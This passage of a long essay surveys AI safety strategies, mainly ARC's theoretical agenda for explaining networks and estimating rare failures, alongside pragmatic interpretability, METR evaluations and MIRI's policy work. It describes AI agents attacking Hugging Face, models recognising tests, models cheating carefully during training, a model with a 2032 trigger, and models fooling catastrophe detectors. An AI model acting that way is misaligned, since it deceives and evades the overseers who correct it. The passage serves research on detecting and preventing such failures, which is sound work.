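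The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, or probing (training a small classifier on the network's internal activity), and designing something more complicated only after these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but they should check what they find against a proxy task. Google DeepMind called on other researchers to join in, while accepting that much of the resulting work would fall outside traditional interpretability.

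In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet, which studied how AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A simple form of steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to the network's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, worked better than complex methods. A team that had only compared complex methods with one another would have missed this.

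The example makes a strong case for experiments. When researchers have a score to beat, they can learn fairly soon that an idea doesn't work, and sometimes that a much easier one does. ARC's search for counterexamples also rules out bad ideas quickly, but it would reject a crude method that happens to work well on real networks.

METR also relies on real models, but for a different purpose. By the time it separated from ARC, it had called responsible scaling policies a promising way to reduce catastrophic risks. A company that promises to strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches some level of ability needs a way to measure that ability, and the public has reason to want an outside check. Evaluations are therefore useful whether or not theory succeeds. Less than two weeks after taking its new name, METR offered a bounty for varied, difficult and well-tested tasks for measuring how AI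 agents perform on their own.

By 2026 evaluators were also investigating what AI agents had done outside their tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated and published its findings in August. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) link to METR's investigation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, when they say that things were much worse than the initial announcements had implied. Evaluators' findings can therefore be useful even to people with little hope for technical fixes.

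Then in November four METR researchers published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic (listed in the references for The Long Game's podcast episode *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). Both studies deal with facts about particular companies and models that mathematics couldn't have established. But neither is meant to produce a way to train safer models, so they don't replace what ARC is trying to do.

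The pragmatic turn in interpretability challenges ARC more directly, and it has critics. One commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had invented the theories. They would have done even worse if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years.

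This defence of curiosity is fair, but it would excuse almost any obscure project, including those that produce nothing useful. ARC also has little need for it, because Christiano and his colleagues can say how their research is supposed to help, from finding explanations to training against the resulting estimates. Their difficulty is that these steps may not be feasible.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an individual researcher's critique, argues that if researchers judge interpretability work only by a score, the projects that survive will be those that beat the score, whether or not anybody understands the network better afterwards. Looking inside a network takes extra effort, and work judged this way has to compete with methods that skip that effort by treating the network as a black box. One example is tools that describe a network's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace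 which part of the activity led to a description, and the tool may make up the thoughts that people are trying to monitor. The critique therefore recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the network or to improving the score.

A commenter under *Returning to ARC* also thought the field was wrong to largely give up on ambitious interpretability. They wanted researchers to understand very small models thoroughly and then work up to larger ones. ARC has taken a step in that direction with its AlgZoo networks, which it released in response to this debate.

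Soares has a more basic objection to relying on today's models. He told Exame that current AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that nobody will get a second chance to learn once they stop failing. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. On this view, a method that scores well on today's models may reveal little about the first model that could take over. People who left theory therefore disagree widely about what can work, since anyone who left for Soares's reasons should also expect little from pragmatic interpretability, while anyone who shares Nanda's confidence in simple methods has no reason to share MIRI's despair.

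Christiano shares some of Soares's worry, but his account of the Hugging Face attack supports the case for experiments. If nothing conceptually new separates that attack from an attempted takeover, today's models are good for studying how the failure arises. They are less reliable for testing a fix, because a model that has learned to cheat more carefully can earn the same score as one that has stopped cheating. ARC wants to tell the two apart by how they work inside. The argument from evidence therefore gives ARC a reason to test its ideas on real networks early. It gives ARC less reason to abandon its goal, unless simple methods turn out to catch careful cheating too.

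### More leverage through policy

MIRI moved to policy partly because it had lost hope in research, and partly because its staff had found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than they expected. In March 2023 *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and for a week it was the most visited page on the magazine's site. Later that year Bourgon attended a U.S. Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking everyone present for their probability of an AI doomsday. Even so, Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and he preferred them only because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

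MIRI said in its 2024 communications strategy that it wants to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments won't go that far yet, it would like them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the idea into a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. Soares told Exame how governments could enforce such an agreement. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so he wants the United States and China to treat the chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between those two countries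 would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone.

By December 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communications, a separate governance team, and a bestselling book. It still supported "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research. Bourgon had testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a colleague had spoken to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verifying what countries do with AI.

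Donors gave MIRI substantial funding, which may reflect approval of its message. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. In June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) again described its work as informing policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance.

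The effect of all this is harder to judge. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI wrote in December 2025 that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action. Soares could later point to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause and to Xi Jinping's remarks about not losing control of the technology. By then, though, AI agents had attacked real companies, which probably alarmed politicians more than the book did. Policy work has produced more visible activity than ARC's theory, but it has not led to the halt that MIRI considers necessary.

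MIRI's staff disagreed about the change. In a note that Bourgon included with the strategy, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as work on safety standards. She also expected that influencing decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI's governance team now does some research of this kind, including work on how to monitor computing power.

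Another risk, according to one commenter, was that MIRI could lose the credibility it needed for other warnings if it told everyone that alignment was hard and there was then apparent progress, real or not. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

Christiano himself moved into policy in 2024, when he left ARC to lead safety work at the U.S. government's AI institute. He returned to theory two years later, and his move doesn't show that he had lost faith in it. He has since argued for policy as a way to keep the option to stop. In his November 2026 lectures, he said that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down later when it matters most. Patel reports that he also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models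 and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being improved, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

His estimates suggest that precautions of this kind matter far more in total than ARC does. According to the introduction to the lectures, he thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In the summer he had put the overall probability at around 20–30%. He may have changed his mind in between, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Taken at face value, they imply that all the precautions he expects would lower the risk by 20 to 30 percentage points, which is 50 to 75 times the 0.4 points he hopes for from ARC.

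But 75 times ARC's five researchers is only 375 people, and many more than that would work on serious precautions in governments and AI companies. If Christiano's estimate for ARC is right, the average theorist there could still reduce the risk by as much as the average person working on precautions. The next person to join either effort might add much more or much less than the average.

The argument from leverage is therefore strongest for Christiano, whom governments and AI companies already consult, and much weaker for a mathematician at ARC with no policy experience. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he may expand his work with governments and AI developers again, but for now he wants to see how far he can take ARC's agenda.

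## Whether every behaviour of a network has an explanation

ARC's agenda starts from the mathematical assumption that when a neural network does something that would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance, the network contains some structure that explains it. ARC also expects this structure to have, in principle, a description compact enough for an algorithm to use. Finding that description is a separate and probably harder problem, and the search can't succeed for a behaviour that has no such description.

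The bet is older than the current agenda. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) described the kind of reasoning the bet depends on and asked whether it could be formalized, as logicians had formalized proof.

### Estimates without proof

Christiano and his co-authors use twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, as their main example. A random number below some large N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if we know nothing about how the two events are related, we can multiply their probabilities. This gives 1/ln² N, or about N/ln² N pairs below N. They call multiplying by default the presumption of independence.

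The resulting estimate can be revised. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%. A correction can also overturn an estimate completely. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that are only one apart, but that prediction fails once we take into account that one number in each pair must be even.

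A mathematician would have to rule out every correlation that could make a claim about twin primes false in order to prove it, including correlations nobody has thought of. A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that always gives a best guess, takes any set of arguments into account, and revises the guess as more arguments arrive. They called this a heuristic estimator and listed six properties that a good one should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

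Even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate when given a valid argument. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and we guess that they add up to 0. A proof that one of them is +1 moves our guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, so our first guess was closer. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), ARC proposed a further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected for any it could predict.

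Sampling avoids most of these difficulties. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 nearly all the time, and this is better evidence than any heuristic argument because the tester can't have overlooked a correlation. But the test doesn't show why the circuit behaves this way. Sampling would give the same answer even if somebody scrambled the circuit's design until nobody could follow it, without changing its outputs. Christiano and his co-authors wanted estimates that, like proofs, come from the circuit's structure.

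### Counting prime factors

In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer illustrates the difference by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (a little over a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If we score each number +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, an average score of 0 means that exactly half of the numbers have an even count.

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. To estimate the average score by sampling, we divide 40 by 1,000 and get 0.04, which implies that 52% of all numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. For the mechanistic estimate, we divide 40 by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004, which implies almost exactly 50%.

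The mechanistic estimate presumes that each number is as likely to score +1 as −1 and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated. We have checked 1,000 of the numbers, and their scores add up to 40. Because we presume the scores are unrelated, we still expect the other billion to contribute 0. Our best guess for the total is therefore 40, which makes the average over all the numbers 40/2³⁰. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it in effect multiplies the 40 by about a million.

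In this case the mechanistic estimate is better. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to 0 as the range grows, and 0.04 is about the error to expect from 1,000 random checks. They haven't proved that the scores are independent. Winer's argument doesn't depend on such a proof, but he claims that if independence fails, somebody could give a reason, and an estimator could use that reason to correct its estimate.

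A mechanistic estimate can be hopeless if the estimator isn't given the reason for a network's behaviour. *Competing with sampling*, Neyman's 2025 progress report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a circuit with n input bits whose average output should be 0 according to a crude argument. An estimator runs the circuit on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, but it must still estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for large n. If the circuit always outputs 1, sampling gets the right answer immediately and the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it could be. Mechanistic estimates can therefore compete with sampling only if there is always a reason that can be supplied.

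### No outrageous coincidences

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, they would look for an explanation and expect to find one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* restates the principle in terms of ARC's own programme, as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it to the estimator.

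Fermat's last theorem is a good example. The presumption of independence predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, though very sparse ones, but it has none. The reason, Christiano and colleagues explain, is that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no such obstacle. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had no solutions either, but the heuristic estimate predicts infinitely many, and a mathematician found one in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

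Such examples are encouraging, but they are a biased sample. When mathematicians explain a surprising fact, the explanation becomes well known. A surprising fact with no explanation would look just like an unsolved problem, so nobody could point to it as a counterexample.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an Alignment Research Center post from early 2025, Neyman proposed a version of the principle for circuits that was precise enough to be shown false. His initial idea, to treat it as a coincidence if a circuit outputs 1 on every input, had two problems. Many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output whatever the input, so this behaviour would not be surprising. A program could also confirm it well enough by trying a few inputs, without any explanation.

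Neyman therefore chose reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A random reversible circuit seems to behave like a random shuffle of all possible inputs. Neyman's circuits turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence, which he calls P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random shuffle each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, or roughly e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 10 the circuit has only 30 bits, but the chance is already about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have P, such as one that flips every bit, and its design shows why: it turns the final zeros into ones.

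Neyman's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists a verifier, a program that reads a circuit together with a piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. Both its running time and the length of the advice may grow only as some fixed power of the circuit's size. The verifier has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with P, some advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

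If Neyman had required 100% instead of 99%, his conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The verifier could then never accept a circuit without P, so the advice would have to prove that the circuit has P. With the 1% allowance, the advice only has to make P plausible. Hilton explained in a discussion of the conjecture that the verifier only needs to find some structure that shows the circuit isn't random, in a way that could lead to P. It could start by counting the gates of each type and checking whether the proportions are unusual.

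The verifier will sometimes accept circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ patterns of the scrambled bits matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in zeros, so P has about a 37% chance of being true. Some of these circuits have P by chance, and the only possible advice for them is that the first n bits never change. The verifier must accept that advice, so it will also accept it for similar circuits without P.

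### Attempts to test the conjecture

Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to show that no circuit has P by luck. The evidence therefore has to come from failed attempts to find a counterexample, and there have been few such attempts so far.

ARC has experimented with small reversible circuits. In an online discussion, Neyman reported that small circuits with property P, generated in a way another reader had proposed, had very obvious structure. The conjecture predicts this, but it's weak evidence because a small circuit has room for only a few simple mechanisms. The worrying case is a large circuit whose structure is too tangled for any short description. Hilton also mentioned that ARC had tried a simpler setting, counting triangles in random networks of points and lines. The no-coincidence principle held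 there, but for a fairly uninteresting reason.

The independent post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weaker form of Neyman's conjecture implies much stronger forms, given one extra assumption that its author considers plausible. This makes the conjecture easier to attack, because if the assumption holds, refuting any of the stronger forms also refutes the weaker one.

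Some people who have thought about the conjecture expect it to fail. In informal notes called *refuting NCP*, a researcher guesses that the principle doesn't hold in general. The researcher expects it to hold for many "squishy systems", meaning roughly those with a compressed description, but only for "dumb reasons". The notes list several attempted refutations, though the researcher marked the early ones as not counting. If the guess is right, that might not be a problem for ARC, because trained networks could be among the systems that compress well.

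Reversible circuits don't look much like neural networks, so John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas brought the question closer to AI. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), they asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, which requires it to give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Researchers need that baseline to tell what would be a coincidence.

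They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed activation function to every result. Using an approximation that suits very wide networks, they tracked how the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs changes from layer to layer. They found that this correlation shrinks towards zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

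The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't, because its average is positive. By their formula, two responses that are uncorrelated at one layer of a ReLU network have a correlation of about 0.32 at the next, and the correlation approaches 1 with each further layer. Subtracting a constant from ReLU so that it averages zero solves the problem.

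Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence in their version is that no input made up entirely of 1s and −1s gives an output in which every number is negative. This property isn't rare enough in the version they wrote. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so if the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks will have the property. A verifier can't accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. Giving the network fewer outputs than inputs would make the property rare.

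With that repair, the proposal seems a sensible target, but another gap is that Dunbar and Aaronson could show only that the dependence in their networks shrinks as a power of the width, while researchers have proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits come exponentially close to independence. Dunbar and Aaronson don't take a side on whether the conjecture is true, but they think that if it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

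In the post proposing the conjecture, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. But Neyman also allows that the formal statement might turn out true or false for some technical reason unrelated to explanations, in which case ARC would revise it. A refutation would therefore start an argument about whether it was evidence against explainability or only exposed a flaw in the formal statement.

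### Counting surprise

Even if explanations exist, ARC needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one. In 2024 it suggested measuring how surprising a behaviour remains once someone has explained it. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

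Both terms are measured in bits. An explanation adds one bit for each yes-or-no feature of the network that it relies on and that could easily have been otherwise. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are. The inputs can be set in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and without an explanation each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the behaviour contains 256 bits of surprise. The table shows how better explanations reduce this number.

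| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left to explain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the full explanation depends on it. A search that kept only large improvements might therefore miss the best explanation.

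In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that for large networks. A proof about a network has to put a worst-case limit on every interaction between its parts, even those that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose one neuron detects curves and passes its signal to another. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, whereas a heuristic explanation can assume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

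ARC tests whether an explanation is good enough by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC could apply this test to its example circuit because the person who built the circuit knew how it was made. For a trained network, ARC would first have to work out how many bits of optimisation the training supplied and how many bits a complicated explanation adds to the total. Neither is easy. Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC had previously had no particular benchmark for deciding that its methods were "good enough". Sampling provides one, since anyone can run a network on random inputs and compare the errors with those of ARC's methods.

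### The matching sampling principle

ARC now states its bet as the matching sampling principle (MSP). Neyman's progress report for the Alignment Research Center begins with a simple version. For every type of network M, there should be an estimator G that works for every possible setting θ of the network's parameters, as long as it receives a suitable explanation π. The explanation can't be longer than a constant multiple of θ. For any tolerance ε above zero, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

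1. It runs in a time of order 1/ε² forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network on one input.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)], where E and Var are the mean and variance over random inputs x.
3. It is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves. If ε is 0.01, for example, sampling means running the network on 10,000 inputs. If the network outputs 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025, which means the estimate has to be within 0.005 of the truth.

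ARC limits the length of the explanation for two reasons. It wants to build the explanation while the network trains, which would be too slow if the explanation were much longer than the list of parameters. Neyman also argues that a network can't contain much more structure than its own size unless the parts of that structure fit together by an outrageous coincidence.

A mechanistic estimator might keep up with sampling by using a circuit's structure. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a crude argument predicts 50%. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, creating a correlation that the crude argument missed, then identifying those shared inputs can explain it.

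Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains the 49%, so the explanation would contain only the fact that the other ninety bits don't matter, and the estimator would have to compute the 1,024 cases. If it had time for only 512, it would compute those and count half of the rest as outputting 1. Sampling would do nearly as well in the same time. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, though it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure.

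### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The simple version has a loophole. The explanation can be as long as the network's parameters, so it could contain the average output, and the estimator could just copy that.

In the version that ARC is willing to defend, Neyman closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, c, which he calls the context. For example, c might be the topic of a conversation and x everything else the user types. The estimator has to estimate the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and ARC requires its squared error, averaged over all contexts, to be no more than ε² times the average variance. With a context of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages to report. An explanation of the permitted length couldn't list them all, so it has to convey something about how the network works.

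The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because some contexts are too hard. Suppose c could be any computer program and the network ran it. The explanation can't depend on c, so an estimator that was accurate for every c would have to understand every program without any help.

This version still doesn't provide a way to find the explanation, so ARC has another called "train and explain". Here a training algorithm turns a string of random bits into the network's parameters. Every such algorithm must have a matching explaining algorithm that starts from the same random bits and produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator then has to compete with sampling, averaged over the random bits as well as the contexts. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the time needed to make a model, which Neyman considers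 a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Christiano's rule of dropping any method that scales worse than the training process comes from the same requirement.

The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true in either version. Suppose a training algorithm tries millions of random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The explaining algorithm can observe this process and report that the network is an extreme case, but it can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without one. Neyman accepts this because the report reflects a fact about how the network came about. He applies the same reasoning to the main version, where the explanation may assert that the network is an extreme case even though there was no training process to observe.

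I think this makes the principle easier to believe but also less impressive.

An explanation that only states a coincidence isn't really a reason for it in Gowers's sense, so the MSP is weaker than his principle. Neyman considered making the estimator check the explanation, but that would multiply its running time by the number of parameters, making it a billion times slower for a network with a billion parameters.

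### An undefined word

The MSP depends on its third condition, that the method be "mechanistic", but ARC has no formal definition of that term. Without this condition, the principle would be true but useless, because ordinary sampling keeps within the time limit and, on average, the error limit without explaining anything.

Winer's working rule in his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to a network's parts as well as the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't be based on the assumption that they usually do. ARC is this strict because a model that games its training could behave well in every test, and its parts could look harmless separately but produce harmful behaviour together.

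A ban on randomness wouldn't capture the idea because, as Christiano and his co-authors pointed out in 2022, a program could pick its test inputs by a complicated fixed rule and still in effect be sampling. A ban would also rule out acceptable uses of randomness. The estimator in Winer's prime factor example may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others. Winer also accepts ordinary sampling for facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Training may have shaped a model to fool its developers, whereas data about the world isn't shaped that way unless somebody has tampered with it.

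The missing definition does little harm when ARC is studying a particular algorithm. Its researchers can see how the algorithm works, anyone can measure its errors, and Neyman says their opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide the research. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for negative results. To show that no mechanistic estimator can match sampling on some network, a critic would have to say what a mechanistic estimator is, and ARC could always reply that the critic had left out the right kind. So when Christiano calls ARC's bet falsifiable, he can't mean that someone could disprove the MSP as it stands. ARC could find out that the bet was wrong only if its researchers failed repeatedly on particular networks, or if someone refuted a related, fully formal claim such as the circuit conjecture.

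The gap could also hinder Christiano's plan to hand technical work to AI systems. An AI system that has to beat a numerical score might do so with a disguised form of sampling, and a person would have to notice this.

### From the worst case to the average case

In 2021 ARC rejected any idea that failed in even one plausible story. The main version of the MSP is similarly strict, because it has to hold for every setting of the parameters. The "train and explain" version is slightly less strict. It has to hold for every training algorithm, but the estimator may do badly after an unlucky run if it does well enough on average.

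ARC's results so far are mostly about an easier, average-case version of the problem. Winer states the MSP this way in his overview, requiring the estimator to match sampling only on average over random instances of a type of network. ARC's best-developed algorithm, for MLPs with random weights, addresses this version. In Neyman's notation, the random weights are the context c, there are no parameters θ, and the explanation is empty.

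These results support the presumption of independence more than the no-coincidence principle. They show that good default guesses can compete with sampling where there is little structure to find, but obtaining these results has not yet required explaining any structure. Under the 2021 rule, a breaker could dismiss them by saying that training produces weights unlike random ones. Neyman described ARC's work on two-layer networks with a trained second layer as its first serious attempt at trained or worst-case weights, and that work was still incomplete in 2025.

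ARC hopes to use compression to get from random networks to all networks. Suppose it had an estimator that worked, without any explanation, on every network that nobody could describe more briefly than by listing its parameters. If another network had structure that would make this estimator inaccurate, that structure should also allow a shorter description, from which a program could quickly rebuild the network. The estimator could then use that description as the explanation and work from it instead of the original parameters. In Winer's version of the idea, a very unusual set of weights may be typical of some other distribution, which the explanation would identify.

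Winer tries this on AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describes the network completely. But running that program means training AlphaZero again, which takes far too long for an estimator. He suggests that the explanation might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

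Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. A network scrambled this way could still have a short explanation, consisting of the original program and the scrambling procedure, but nobody could recover it from the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to record a network's structure as training creates it.

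All of this is still a sketch. Neyman didn't know whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find the compressed description during training. Winer calls many of the ideas half-baked because ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of a network whose structure an estimator needs to know about. He thinks good examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

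## Whether rare failures can be estimated without seeing them

ARC wants a better method than sampling because sampling reveals almost nothing about very rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion and a developer tests it on a million, the developer has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. The test would look the same if the failure rate were one in a trillion, or zero. Low-probability estimation is the problem of telling these cases apart without running enough tests to see a failure.

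### Why such rare failures matter

A popular model may handle far more inputs after release than its developers could test, so even a one-in-a-billion failure may eventually happen. The inputs may also change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that works out the current year from whatever it reads. It behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. It would pass every ordinary test before 2032, but after that almost every input would contain the trigger.

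Developers could test the model by showing it newspaper articles with the dates changed to 2032. But a capable model might spot an inconsistency, such as an unlikely president, and work out that it is being tested. Hilton suggests filling in such details at random. Most of the articles would be unconvincing, but a few might be correct in every detail by chance. Developers wouldn't have to find those few if they could estimate how often the model would fail across the whole collection.

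An algorithm might estimate how often a rare failure occurs by examining the network itself. Suppose three neurons each check a different detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three fire. The algorithm could find this structure and estimate how often the three would fire together, even if nobody had found an input that makes them all fire.

### Training against the estimate

Neyman's progress report for the Alignment Research Center shows how developers could use such estimates in training. They would first build a catastrophe detector C, which reads the output of the model M and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a group of AI systems that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. The developers would then do two things at the same time:

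1. Search for a distribution of inputs, D, that makes the average value of C(M(x)) as high as possible.
2. Train M to make that average as low as possible.

This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. Here they look for a distribution of inputs instead of individual ones. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, a problem ARC plans to deal with separately. Also, if catastrophes are rare even under D, nearly every sample returns 0, which leaves too little signal to train on.

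Neyman gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the model and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Developers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see all three conditions occur together once. Estimating each condition separately would take about a million samples, or 3 million in total. Each condition would appear only about once in its million samples, so the estimate would be rough, but ten times as many samples would usually bring it within a factor of two of the true value.

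The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### The 2024 experiment

Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, and Hilton tested low-probability estimation on three small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The models were transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then scores each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, the researchers picked a target token and asked how often a random input would make the model output it.

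The researchers defined eight kinds of random input, each between 21 and 34 tokens long. One was made of hexadecimal characters and three of pieces of Python code. The others were English words, Spanish words, a person screaming in capitals, and lists like "A for American R for Return". They drew the tokens independently, so most inputs were gibberish. They developed their methods on four kinds of input and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

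To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs of each kind. They then chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, usually 256 for each kind of input. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 (2¹⁶) runs, so even the most common target would turn up less than once on average.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target. They use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the target is more common and then corrects for the change:

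Probability of target = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if the model outputs the target, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is an input's original probability, q(x) is its probability under the altered distribution, and the average is over inputs drawn from the altered one. If the change makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each hit from it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token separately:

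1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs, at first from the original distribution.
2. Use gradients, which measure how sensitive the target's score is to each part of the input, to estimate how much each possible token would raise that score.
3. Make the helpful tokens more likely, and draw the next batch from the new distribution.
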